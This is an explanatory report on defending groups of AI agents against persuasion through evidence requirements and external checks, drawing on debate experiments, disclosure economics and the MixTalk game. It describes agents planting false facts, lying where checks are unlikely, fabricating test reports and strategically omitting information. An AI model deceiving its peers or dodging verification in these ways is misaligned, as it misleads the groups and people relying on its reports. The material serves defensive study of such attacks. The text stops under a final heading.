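# Evidence requirements and external verification as defenses against persuasion among AI agents

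## The problem and the argument for requiring evidence

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works through a task in steps, using tools to open files, run programs, and send messages. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes agents taking on tasks in shared codebases and markets, and considers it plausible that agents will come to deal with each other more than people do.

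Agents in a group read each other's messages, so each can change what the others conclude. This often helps, because one agent can catch another's mistake. But an agent that argues well for a wrong answer can also talk the others out of a right one. One defense is an evidence requirement, a rule that a claim may influence the group only if it comes with something others can check. External verification means checking the claim against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a database or the output of a program.

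### How a discussion works

Many of the experiments use multi-agent debate, a protocol that goes back to Yilun Du and colleagues. Each agent first answers the same question alone. It then sees the question again with the other agents' answers and reasons, and either keeps or changes its own answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and all agents finish one round before any starts the next. A majority vote usually settles the group's answer. In other setups, one agent makes the decision, either after hearing from its peers or by approving or rejecting another agent's proposal.

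In this report, a persuader is an agent that argues to get a conclusion accepted, whether or not the conclusion is true. Its peers are the other agents in the group, whose beliefs or decisions it tries to change. A persuader need not be malicious. Its operator may have told it to get a proposal approved, or it may be honestly mistaken.

In most of these experiments, persuading an agent means getting it to change its answer, which it may do without changing its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had scripted peers unanimously assert a wrong answer, then examined the internal activity of the agents that gave in. Those agents still represented the fact from which their original answer followed. This makes little difference to a group that votes, because the vote counts only the answers agents state.

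### How far a persuader gets without a defense

In an early test, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put one adversary among three debaters, and the group's accuracy generally fell by between 10% and almost 40%.

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, through five rounds of debate on hard mathematics problems. They then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With an honest newcomer, the honest agents ended with 71% of their answers right, compared with 42% for the three copies on their own. With a newcomer prompted to commit to a wrong answer, give brief plausible reasons and avoid hedging, they ended at 22%. Of the answers that honest agents changed after first seeing their peers' answers, 89% ended up wrong in the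 group of three copies, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one. So most of the damage came from losing the corrections that an honest newcomer would have brought.

The size of the effect varies greatly with the model under attack. Nilayam and colleagues made one of three identical models the adversary. For problems that all the honest agents had solved at first, they counted how often at least one of those agents no longer had the right answer by the end. This rate rose from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama-3.1-70B but showed no clear change for GPT-4.1, going from 8.7% to 9.1%.

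A smaller model can persuade a larger one. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) on three tasks with two possible labels, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. A model labeled a text alone, saw one peer's opposite label with an explanation, and labeled the text again. Its susceptibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, was how far the probability of the peer's label shifted over ten repetitions. Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5. In the Gemma and Llama families, the small model influenced the large one about as much as the large one influenced it, or more, though small Qwen models had little influence on large ones. The shift depended more on the model receiving the explanation than on the model giving it. Consistency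 when working alone did not protect a model from influence. Gemma-27B gave the same label every time on 99.95% of the sarcasm texts when alone, but had a susceptibility of 0.89. These scores count shifts toward the correct label as well as away from it, and on the sarcasm task the exchange mostly improved accuracy.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the harm a single false argument can do. Ni selected 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening runs, then added a short note naming a wrong option. When the note came before the question and included a persuasive false rationale written by another model, the error rate rose from 1% to 67%. A note without a rationale did the most harm when placed just before the model answered, causing errors on about 22% of the questions. Ni tested only Qwen3.5-27B,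 and models differ widely in how readily they defer.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that wrong peers influenced models more than correct peers did. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six scripted peers and answered again. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. With six wrong peers, they abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, and with six correct peers, they corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. Part of this gap probably arises because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder. The peers also gave no reasons, and a model may need reasons more to find a new answer than to doubt the one it has.

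A lone persuader fails in many groups. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave one deciding agent five advisers and varied how many argued for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but accuracy collapsed at three, when the adversaries became the majority. Even a single adversary did more damage when it wrote longer messages. Groups can also go wrong without an adversary. *SLMJury* (2026) analyzes one debate among three copies of a small model, in which the correct agent gave way to its mistaken peers in 35–40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed.

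Many of these models are small or old by late 2026. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in more realistic work. In three of its settings, an agent submits a proposal, and a reviewing agent with access to the relevant policy documents approves or rejects it. Every proposal contains a reason to reject it, such as a known type of security flaw in the code-review setting. Proposers that tried to persuade raised the approval rate by about 18 percentage points, averaged over the three settings, with the largest effect in code review. Proposers that tried to deceive by planting false facts raised it by about 35 points. Both figures somewhat overstate the proposer's effect, because it could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision. The 18-point figure excludes conversations in which graders caught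 the proposer in a false claim, so a fair amount of influence seems to work without any lie that a fact check could catch.

All of these persuaders relied on prompts or scripts, but developers can also train a model to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for good results. It practiced against a single listener, Qwen3-14B. A comparison model trained with a standard method won acceptance in about 24% of conversations and left 49% undecided. The paper's own model left only 17.5% undecided and was rejected in 9.2%, and the main gain was in full acceptance. The study measured acceptance in a persuasion dialogue, so it does not show how often such a model could plant a false fact.

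### Why stubbornness is not enough

Making agents harder to persuade can protect their correct answers, but it can also keep them from correcting their mistakes. When Ni showed the model a correct worked answer again before a false note arrived, the model kept its answer much more often. But when Ni showed it a wrong first answer in the same way, the share of errors that a bare correct note could repair fell from 80% to 23%. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before settling on a final answer, the models made fewer changes overall, including fewer good ones.

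Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* gives a short proof that partly explains this. When an agent changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers, the change is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct. A filter that blocks harmful changes and allows the rest must therefore identify the cases in which the agent was right at first. It can do this no better than the agent's own signals, such as its stated confidence or internal activity, allow. Hu measured how well these signals separate right first answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the AUROC ranged from about 0.64 to 0.89.

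If an agent's own signals cannot tell true claims from false ones, it needs information from elsewhere. Hu names an external verifier and retrieved evidence as candidates, but measured the benefit only of a more varied set of peers. Qu and colleagues also conclude that groups should verify their peers' answers instead of just adding them up. The case for requiring evidence rests partly on agents' gullibility, and partly on the fact that a check can in principle stop a false claim and let a true one through, which stubbornness cannot do.

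### The defense as a procedure

The procedure starts when an agent, possibly the persuader, makes a claim and attaches evidence, which may be a link to a document, a test that others can run or the recorded output of a tool. A checker compares the claim with the evidence. The checker may be one of the peers, a separate agent with no stake in the outcome, an ordinary program such as a test runner, an outside service or a person. The claim's verification status records whether anyone has checked it, who did so and what they found. An acceptance rule then determines how the group treats claims that passed, claims that failed and claims that nobody checked. The system's operator normally writes this rule. Each peer may apply it to its own reasoning, or a coordinating agent or a program may apply it for everyone.

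One agent can play several of these parts. A peer that opens a link and then votes is both checker and decider, which is fine. But if the persuader checks its own claim, the group is again relying on the persuader's word.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models from seven companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% before the exchange and on 95.2% after one round, while their accuracy changed by less than a point. Arguments contributed little to this rise. Asking the judges to look again without seeing their peers' responses produced 79.6% of it, and showing them the peers' verdicts without reasons raised that share to 91.5%. An evidence requirement that covers arguments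 but not bare verdicts would therefore miss most of whatever influence the peers had.

The timing of the check also matters. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on the code. Before the judges exchanged views, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, each time for the better. After one round of exchange it changed none, because a single vote cannot overturn a near-unanimous panel. Shu advises running the check before the judges see each other's views or even take a second look. Letting a failed test veto acceptance, whatever the vote, would also avoid the problem, provided the test is good.

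An invented example makes the parts concrete. Four agents maintain the server that takes orders for an online shop. One of them has written a change that deletes the code for an old message format, and the team must decide whether to merge it, that is, to make it part of the shared code. The author is the persuader. It makes three claims:

- The manual of the messaging library lists the old format as optional. The author attaches a link to the page, and any peer can open it.
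- With the old code gone, the server still processes orders in the new format. The author attaches a test, and any peer can run it.
- No customer's app still sends orders in the old format. Only someone who can see the live network traffic could confirm this, and nobody in the team can.

This report calls these the manual claim, the test claim and the traffic claim. The traffic claim is uncheckable, which means no peer can test it with the access, time and tools available when the team must decide. Suppose it is also false and a few thousand old phones still send orders in the old format. If the team merges the change, the shop loses those orders.

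A lenient acceptance rule would let the traffic claim into the discussion with the label "unverified", while a strict one would discard it. A third option is to hold the merge until a person with access to the traffic has checked the claim, which is safer but slower.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for the defense is simple enough to write out in full.

1. The check separates true claims from false ones.
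2. The result of the check is genuine and reaches the decision intact.
3. Somebody performs the check on the claims that matter, and the group acts on the result.
4. Claims that are each true do not add up to a false conclusion.
5. The group can check the decisive claims.

Therefore a persuader cannot move the group to a falsehood.

If the premises hold, a persuader cannot move the group to a false conclusion. Under an evidence requirement, a persuader can move the group only through claims that the group accepts. The group can check the decisive claims (premise 5), somebody does check them and the group acts on the results (premise 3), and those results are the real ones (premise 2). Since the check separates true claims from false ones (premise 1), every decisive claim that the group accepts is true, so the conclusion cannot be false (premise 4).

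Requiring evidence does not guarantee that the group will find the right answer. A group that started out wrong can stay wrong, and it will give no weight to a true claim whose author has no evidence at hand.

Each premise can fail in the merge decision. Premise 1 fails if the manual page is real but describes a different version of the library, or if the test never sends the kind of order that would crash the server. It also fails if the checker mistakes an invented source for a real one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies how training for persuasion affects the fabrication of evidence.

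Premise 2 fails if the author never runs the test and types out a convincing report of a successful run. A label alone can change a model's answers. Ni cites a comparison by Kumar and Chopra in which a note that invoked a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers, but under 1% of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Premise 3 fails if three busy reviewers see a link, each assume that one of the others has opened it, and vote.

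The manual claim and the test claim together illustrate premise 4. Both are true and both pass their checks, so a team that hears only these two has good reason to merge a change that will lose orders. A better test or a closer reading of the manual would not help, because neither claim contains an error.

Premise 5 fails for the traffic claim. A team with a strict rule is safe from this lie, but it still has to decide whether to merge the change, and it doesn't know whether anyone uses the old format. Its decision then depends on its default. If the default is to merge whatever has passed the team's checks, the author gets the change merged without needing the traffic claim.

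## What changes when a message can be checked: theory and a test with language models

Checks filter a persuader's claims, and a persuader that expects a check will also choose its claims differently. Economists have worked out how in two-player models, where a sender knows something and a receiver has to act without knowing it. In a group of agents, the sender is the persuader and the receiver is a peer that makes the decision.

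Most of this theory covers two extreme cases. In one, the receiver can verify nothing. In the other, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Teams of agents usually fall between the two, because they can check some claims but lack the time or access to check the rest.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that the receiver cannot verify and that does not itself affect the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information such messages can convey when both players are rational but want different things. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither player gains by changing its behavior alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. In the most informative equilibrium,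 the receiver does better when the players' interests are closer.

For example, suppose an agent tells a peer what fraction of a day a job will take, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The peer wants an accurate estimate, but the agent wants some slack, so it would like the peer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the peer believed exact figures, the agent would always add 0.1, so the peer cannot take them at face value.

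The agent can still credibly say "short" or "long" if the cutoff between them is 0.3. The peer then estimates 0.15 after "short" and 0.65 after "long". An agent whose job takes exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. Agents with shorter jobs prefer "short", and those with longer jobs prefer "long". If the agent wanted only 0.01 of slack, it could credibly distinguish up to seven intervals of job length. If it wanted 0.25 or more, the peer could learn nothing from its messages.

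A persuader that wants the same conclusion regardless of the truth is in an even weaker position. The author of the change to the shop's server wants a merge whether or not old phones still send orders in the old format. If one message about the traffic made a merge more likely than another, the author would send it whether or not it was true. Rational peers would therefore learn nothing from the traffic claim and ignore it.

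Language models often fail to ignore such claims. The false rationale that misled Qwen3.5-27B in Ni's experiment was cheap talk. A strict acceptance rule discards unchecked claims, so it makes gullible agents treat an interested party's cheap talk as rational peers would. But when the claims come from a colleague with the same goals, the rule discards information that a rational peer would use.

### Hard evidence and the unraveling argument

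Hard evidence is evidence that a sender can show or withhold but cannot forge. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how much it matters that the evidence can't be forged. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, for instance because the buyer can try the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that bears on the purchase, using an argument he credits largely to Grossman.

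Economists call this argument unraveling. In a simple example, an agent proposes a program whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The agent has a test report that shows the true number, and it wants its peers to estimate the quality as high as possible. If it stays silent, its peers' estimate is the average quality of all the programs whose agents would have stayed silent.

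| Qualities that stay silent | Peers' estimate after silence | Best silent quality that gains by showing its report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Each agent can foresee these steps without going through them one at a time, so every agent with a quality above 1 shows its report, and the peers take silence to mean a quality of 1. Vague statements do not help either. If an agent truthfully reports "at least 3", its peers assume exactly 3, because an agent with a 4 would have shown it.

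In Milgrom's proof, any agent can show its report and have its quality estimated correctly, so no agent accepts a lower estimate. Rational peers understand how agents choose what to show, so their estimates are right on average. If no estimate is too low and the average is correct, none can be too high, so every estimate equals the agent's true quality.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- The sender has the evidence, and the receiver knows this. In Milgrom's model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
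- The sender cannot forge the evidence.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing.
- The sender always wants a higher estimate, and the receiver knows this. A group that does not know which conclusion a persuader favors cannot tell which omissions to suspect.
- The receiver can take in everything that the sender shows.
- The receiver treats silence as bad news.

Even a small cost of showing evidence stops the unraveling early. Kevin Smith derives the condition for this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and showing the evidence costs the sender 0.1. Senders below some threshold T stay silent, and their average quality is T/2. A sender at the threshold gets T − 0.1 by showing its evidence and T/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so T is 0.2, and the worst fifth of senders stay silent. For an agent, the cost might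 be the computing time for a long test.

A receiver with little time also learns less. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's data points, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer protects himself by assuming that the omitted data points are no better than the worst one he saw. An agent with a short deadline needs to make the same assumption, but it may not do so unless someone designs it to.

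In a simple disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders showed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as expected. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Agents that meet for one task and never learn how their decisions turned out get no such feedback.

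### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unraveling also fails when an honest sender might have no evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove this, so investors cannot tell a manager with nothing to report from one hiding bad news.

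How much bad news senders can hide follows from a short calculation. Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each sender has evidence with probability one half, whatever its quality. Senders with evidence show it if their quality is above some threshold T and otherwise stay silent. The silent senders are then of two kinds:

- Half of all senders have no evidence. Their average quality is 1/2.
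- A further T/2 of all senders have evidence but hide it. Their average quality is T/2.

The receiver sees only silence and estimates the average over both kinds:

(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A sender exactly at the threshold T does equally well by showing its evidence or staying silent. Showing the evidence leads to an estimate of T, and silence leads to an estimate of (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T). Setting these equal gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

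So every sender with evidence of a quality below about 0.414 stays silent, and the receiver estimates 0.414 for all silent senders. About 29% of the silent senders are hiding evidence. Their average quality is 0.207, so the receiver's estimate is twice their true average. Their silence also lowers the estimate for honest senders with no evidence, whose average quality is 0.5.

Even a slight doubt about whether the sender has evidence lets low-quality senders hide theirs. If p is the probability that a sender has none, the same calculation gives T = √p / (1 + √p). When only one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, those with a quality below about 0.09 can still pretend to have none. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, similarly found in a more general model that uncertainty about what the sender knows rules out an equilibrium in which senders tell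 the whole truth.

A stricter receiver could announce that it will rate every silent sender as 0. Every sender with evidence would then show it, but the receiver would badly underrate the half of senders who have none. Its average squared error, a standard measure of how far estimates fall from the truth, would rise from 0.057 to 0.167. The rule makes sense only for a group that would much rather lose a good proposal than accept a bad one.

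It is better to let peers see whether a test was run, because otherwise an agent that disliked the result can say it never ran the test. If all tests run on a shared server that lists every run, p falls for test results, and peers can infer that an agent that doesn't report a listed run is hiding a result it disliked. In the shop's team, such a list would cover the test claim but not the traffic claim, because the peers would still not know whether the author ever looked at the traffic.

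### When checks catch only some lies

In disclosure theory the sender cannot lie. Most groups of agents can achieve this only in part, because they check some claims and not others, and because a check can miss a false claim. Whether lying pays then depends on three quantities. Let G be what the persuader gains from an undetected lie, F what a caught lie costs it, and c the probability that the group catches a lie. Compared with telling the truth, a lie brings on average

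(1 − c) × G − c × F

This is positive, and lying benefits the liar, only when the probability c that the group catches a lie is below G/(G + F).

Suppose the author of the shop's change gains 10 points from a successful lie and loses 40 if the lie is caught. The author gains on average by lying unless the team catches at least 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, of lies. The author makes ten claims, one of them false. The reviewers check two claims at random, and a check exposes a false claim 90% of the time, so they catch the lie with probability 2/10 × 0.9, or 18%. The author then gains one point on average by lying. If the reviewers check three claims, the probability rises to 27% and the author loses 3.5 points on average.

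The reviewers must choose which claims to check at random, or at least unpredictably. If the author knows their choices in advance, it can put the lie in a claim they won't check, where the lie has no chance of being discovered and so no penalty can deter it. The same is true of a lie in a claim that can't be checked, such as the traffic claim.

Raising F can reduce the need for checks. With a penalty of 90 instead of 40, the team would need to catch only 10% of lies. But if checkers sometimes reject true claims, a heavy penalty gives honest agents a reason to withhold useful information.

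A group could also punish omissions. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models companies that have a legal duty to disclose important information but still weigh the penalty for hiding it against the benefit. An omission is usually harder to prove than a lie, though, because someone has to show that the agent had the information.

Some agents lose nothing when a lie fails, so F is 0. The threshold G/(G + F) then equals 1, and lying benefits them on average whenever it has any chance of success. For example, an agent that exists for a single task has no reputation to protect and no later dealings in which peers could punish it. Its operator might lose something, but this deters the agent only if the operator cares about the loss and controls what the agent does. More generally, a penalty deters a model only if its training or instructions make it act to avoid the penalty.

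If penalties do not deter an agent, checks help only by catching its lies. A team that catches 18% of lies may deter an author who faces a penalty of 50, but it stops only that 18% if the author faces no penalty. Even if each check catches 90% of lies, an agent that can submit a new lie after each rejection has about a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten through. The group can limit repeated attempts by excluding the agent after its first caught lie, even if the threat of exclusion does not deter it.

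### MixTalk, a game with partial checks

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested how language models behave when a receiver can check only part of what a sender says. In their game, MixTalk, one sender knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4, and one receiver has to estimate them all.

Three scenarios make the attributes concrete: a job application, a medical insurance claim and an advertisement for a used car. In each, half the attributes are verifiable, meaning the receiver has a tool that can check them. For example, the receiver can check an applicant's score on a coding test but not the applicant's teamwork.

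The sender writes a single message. It chooses which attributes to make claims about and what values to claim, and adds a short statement in the style of a cover letter. Each claim has a cost, much as gathering documents would. The receiver reads the message and may then use its tools to make checks, each of which also has a cost. It can make two to four checks in games with 12 attributes and three to eight in games with 24. Some tools are always accurate and others are unreliable.

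Both players know the rules, including what the other wants. The sender does best when the receiver's estimate is correct on some attributes and high on others. Both players also know how the attributes depend on each other, so a check on one attribute can limit what the sender can plausibly claim about another that the receiver has no tool to check. For example, in the shorter job application, an applicant's commitment to a start date cannot exceed the applicant's availability, which the receiver can check.

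If a perfect tool contradicts any claim, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion, and the deduction for making claims still applies. The receiver gets full marks for accuracy, however poor its other estimates are. A sender caught lying therefore loses what it would have earned by being honest, and this amount is F in the inequality. A sender that would earn 0.5 honestly and 0.6 with an undetected lie should lie only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. A sender has little to lose from getting caught if its honest message would earn little.

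Each of five models played as sender against all five as receiver, including a copy of itself. Each pairing played 90 episodes, split evenly across 15 versions of the game. The ratings in the table combine games with 12 and 24 attributes, and come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning head-to-head results into scores. The last two columns give the receiver's accuracy and what it paid for checks, first with 12 attributes and then with 24.

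| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 1.03 / 0.74 |

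### Skill at persuading and skill at checking

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are largely inversely related. Gemini was the best receiver but a poor sender, while Kimi was a strong sender but a weak receiver. But the pattern holds only among the four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.1 mini, the only non-reasoning model, had the lowest rating in both roles. When it is included, the models' ranking as senders is almost unrelated to their ranking as receivers.

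The receiver ratings also depend more on how little a model spends on checks than on how well it resists persuasion. All five models had similar accuracy, within 0.03 of each other in the smaller games and 0.02 in the larger ones, but their spending on checks differed more than threefold. GPT-4.1 mini estimated the attributes about as well as the others and came last because it spent so much on checks. That spending might be acceptable in a group where a wrong decision costs far more than a check. So the tournament does not show that good persuaders are easy to fool, and an operator who needs a checker should test candidates as checkers, with realistic prices for checks.

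As senders, the models mostly lied where the inequality predicts. In the smaller games, Grok, Kimi and GPT-5 mini distorted unverifiable attributes more than verifiable ones. GPT-5 mini scored 0.21 for unverifiable attributes and 0.04 for verifiable ones, on a scale that weights each distortion by how much the attribute matters to the sender. Gemini distorted both kinds about equally. Kimi's aggressive lying made it the top sender in the smaller games, but in the larger ones receivers caught its false claims more often, and Grok overtook it. Grok lied about as much as Kimi but was caught far less often, perhaps because it chose more carefully what to leave out.

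GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims, even about attributes that nobody could check. It earned 0.46 on average as a sender, compared with 0.52 for Grok and Kimi. Gemini, which did lie, earned 0.45. The models differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the value of lying, but it appears to have been fairly small with partial checks and a heavy penalty. Gemini's low score probably has more to do with how little it communicated. Its messages left out about half of what mattered in the smaller games and three quarters in the larger ones, and a judge model rated its arguments about 1 out of 5, while every other sender scored close to 4.

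No model was best against every opponent. In the smaller games, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver were each the best available choice against the other. The larger games had no such stable pair, because each change of receiver made a different sender the better choice. Evaluating a receiver against a single persuader can therefore give a misleading picture of how well it will resist others.

The tournament also provides limited evidence of how models interpret silence. For each receiver, Mahmud and colleagues measured how far its estimates of omitted attributes fell below the average it should expect before reading the message. In the smaller games, all five receivers' estimates were somewhat below that average. In the larger games, the estimates from Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini were not. This measure includes attributes on which the sender wants an accurate estimate, where silence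 is no reason for suspicion, and a sender may also stay silent to avoid the cost of making a claim. Still, unraveling depends on receivers treating silence as bad news, and these three models may not do so when a message omits many attributes.

### Guidance distilled from the tournament

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve a receiver without retraining it. For each episode, they identified the receiver that had scored best against the same sender, then calculated how often these best receivers checked each attribute a sender had made a claim about and how much of their budget they used. They added these figures to the prompt for Grok, which had judged well but spent too much on checks, and advised it to spend at most 1.25 times the best receivers' average.

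In the larger games, the guidance raised Grok's score as a receiver by 6.5%. Grok's regret, the gap to the best score any receiver had achieved in the same episode, fell by 23.6% against the sender for which that gap was widest. In the smaller games, the score rose by 0.8% and regret fell by 5.1%. Most of the improvement came from spending up to 18.7% less on checks, with no loss of accuracy. Grok therefore resisted persuasion as well as before while spending less, which matters when a group has many claims to check and a fixed budget.

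The test reused messages the senders had written for the original tournament, so the senders could not adapt. This favors the guidance, because a sender that knew which attributes the receiver tended to check could lie about the others instead. A receiver that follows published statistics is also easier to predict than one that picks attributes at random.

### From lying to omission

The most informative experiment on evidence requirements compares three versions of the game. In all three, Grok played the sender and GPT-5 mini played the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver had no tools and the sender could make claims for free. The standard version allowed partial checks. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender made a claim about.

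Without checks, Grok lied much more about both verifiable and unverifiable attributes. With full disclosure, it made almost no false claims about verifiable attributes and instead left out the unfavorable ones. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure, less accurate with partial checks and least accurate without any. As checks weakened, it also doubted more true claims and guessed lower values for omitted attributes. The checks therefore made the persuader more truthful and let the receiver believe honest statements.

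Disclosure theory predicts the move from lying to omission, but in its simplest form it also predicts that omission will fail, because receivers will assume the worst. One likely reason omission persisted is that claims in MixTalk are not free. Mahmud and colleagues removed the cost of claims only in the cheap-talk version, so in the disclosure version a silent sender may have been hiding bad news or saving money. The different costs also mean that checks alone do not explain the contrast between the cheap-talk version and the others, since free claims by themselves encourage a sender to say more.

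The comparison also uses only one pair of models. Behavior in the tournament depended strongly on the opponent, so another pair might lie or omit information to a different degree. The direction of the change is easier to trust than its size, because the theory gives an independent reason to expect that direction.

The game's rules also favor the receiver more than conditions in a real group would. The sender always lost its reward when it was caught lying, and its prompt included this rule. A persuader that faced no penalty would have less reason to switch from lying to omission, although its lies about disclosed attributes would still fail under full disclosure. The receiver also knew, for each attribute, whether the sender wanted a high estimate. In a group with a hidden persuader, the peers may not know that anyone has an interest in the outcome.

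Mahmud and colleagues also excluded prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions meant to take control of the receiver. They steered senders toward relevant messages that followed the rules. An attacker who can make the receiver skip its checks or misreport the results need not choose between lying and leaving information out.

Finally, MixTalk has only two agents, and the sender speaks only once. In a larger group, peers could share the work of checking, or each could leave it to the others. If the sender could speak again, it could also see which of its claims the group had checked and adapt its next message.

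## Sources that a peer can open

In MixTalk, the receiver's tools returned the value of an attribute. A citation only leads a peer to a document, and someone still has to check whether the document supports the claim. Asking whether a claim has a source involves four separate questions, and a persuader can succeed if the group skips any one of them.

### Four questions about a citation

| Question | How to check it | What a program can settle |
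|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link, or look up the title in a catalogue | Nearly everything |
| Does it support the claim? | Find the passage and compare it with the claim | Whether an exact quotation appears in the document. A paraphrase needs a reader, human or model |
| Is it reliable? | Look at its author, date and method, and at other sources on the same point | Dates, version numbers, retractions, lists of approved publishers |
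| Is it independent of the persuader? | Trace who wrote it, who paid for it and who could have edited it | Edit histories in systems the group controls, but little on the open web |

Suppose the author of the shop's change supports the traffic claim by citing page 14 of a fictional *App Update Survey 2026* for the figure that 99% of users install app updates within 90 days. The shop's app switched to the new format a year ago, so if the figure is right, hardly any phones should still send the old format.

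A program follows the link and finds a document with the right title and year, so the source exists. If the link had failed, the program could not have told whether the survey was invented or the page had moved. Either way, the team could disregard the reference until the author supplied a working link.

The next check is whether the source supports the claim that no customer uses the old format. A text search finds "99%" on page 14, so the quotation is genuine, but the full sentence shows that the figure covers only people who have switched on automatic updates. Even a figure of 99% for all users would not support the claim, because the remaining 1% would be 3,000 phones if the shop has 300,000 customers.

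The survey is also not very reliable. Its publisher sells a service that delivers app updates, and the survey relied on 400 volunteers describing their habits instead of a count of devices. A program could have found the publication date, but judging the method takes a person or a capable model.

The link is not independent of the author because it opens a copy in the team's shared folder, where the author can edit files. A peer should fetch the survey from the publisher's own site. The author also cites a magazine article with the same figure, but the magazine took it from the survey, so the team has only one source.

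This citation would have passed a check for a working link, even one that also compared quotations with the source. Checking that a source exists takes almost no time, so a program can do it for every citation. Judging a source's reliability and tracing its origin take longer, so a team may want to do this only for citations that would change its decision.

Whether a source supports the claim deserves the most attention, because even honest agents go beyond their sources. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate system that measures this. A model splits each answer into statements and judges whether the documents the agent retrieved support each one. The share of supported statements is the answer's faithfulness score. Many answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, so 20% to 30% of their statements lacked support in those documents.

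Jeong and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.7 because a stricter one would reject many reasonable answers and prolong the debate. That is sensible for honest agents, but an average is a poor test of an agent trying to persuade. An answer with nine supported statements and one invented one scores 0.9, so it passes even if the invented statement decides the matter.

Honest agents also cite sources that do not exist. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested whether models can supply correct citations to court decisions from memory and found that they struggle to do so. A heavy penalty for citing a nonexistent source would therefore punish honest agents too. Requiring agents to retrieve a document before citing it would leave them little excuse for citing one that does not exist.

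### Citations that nobody opens

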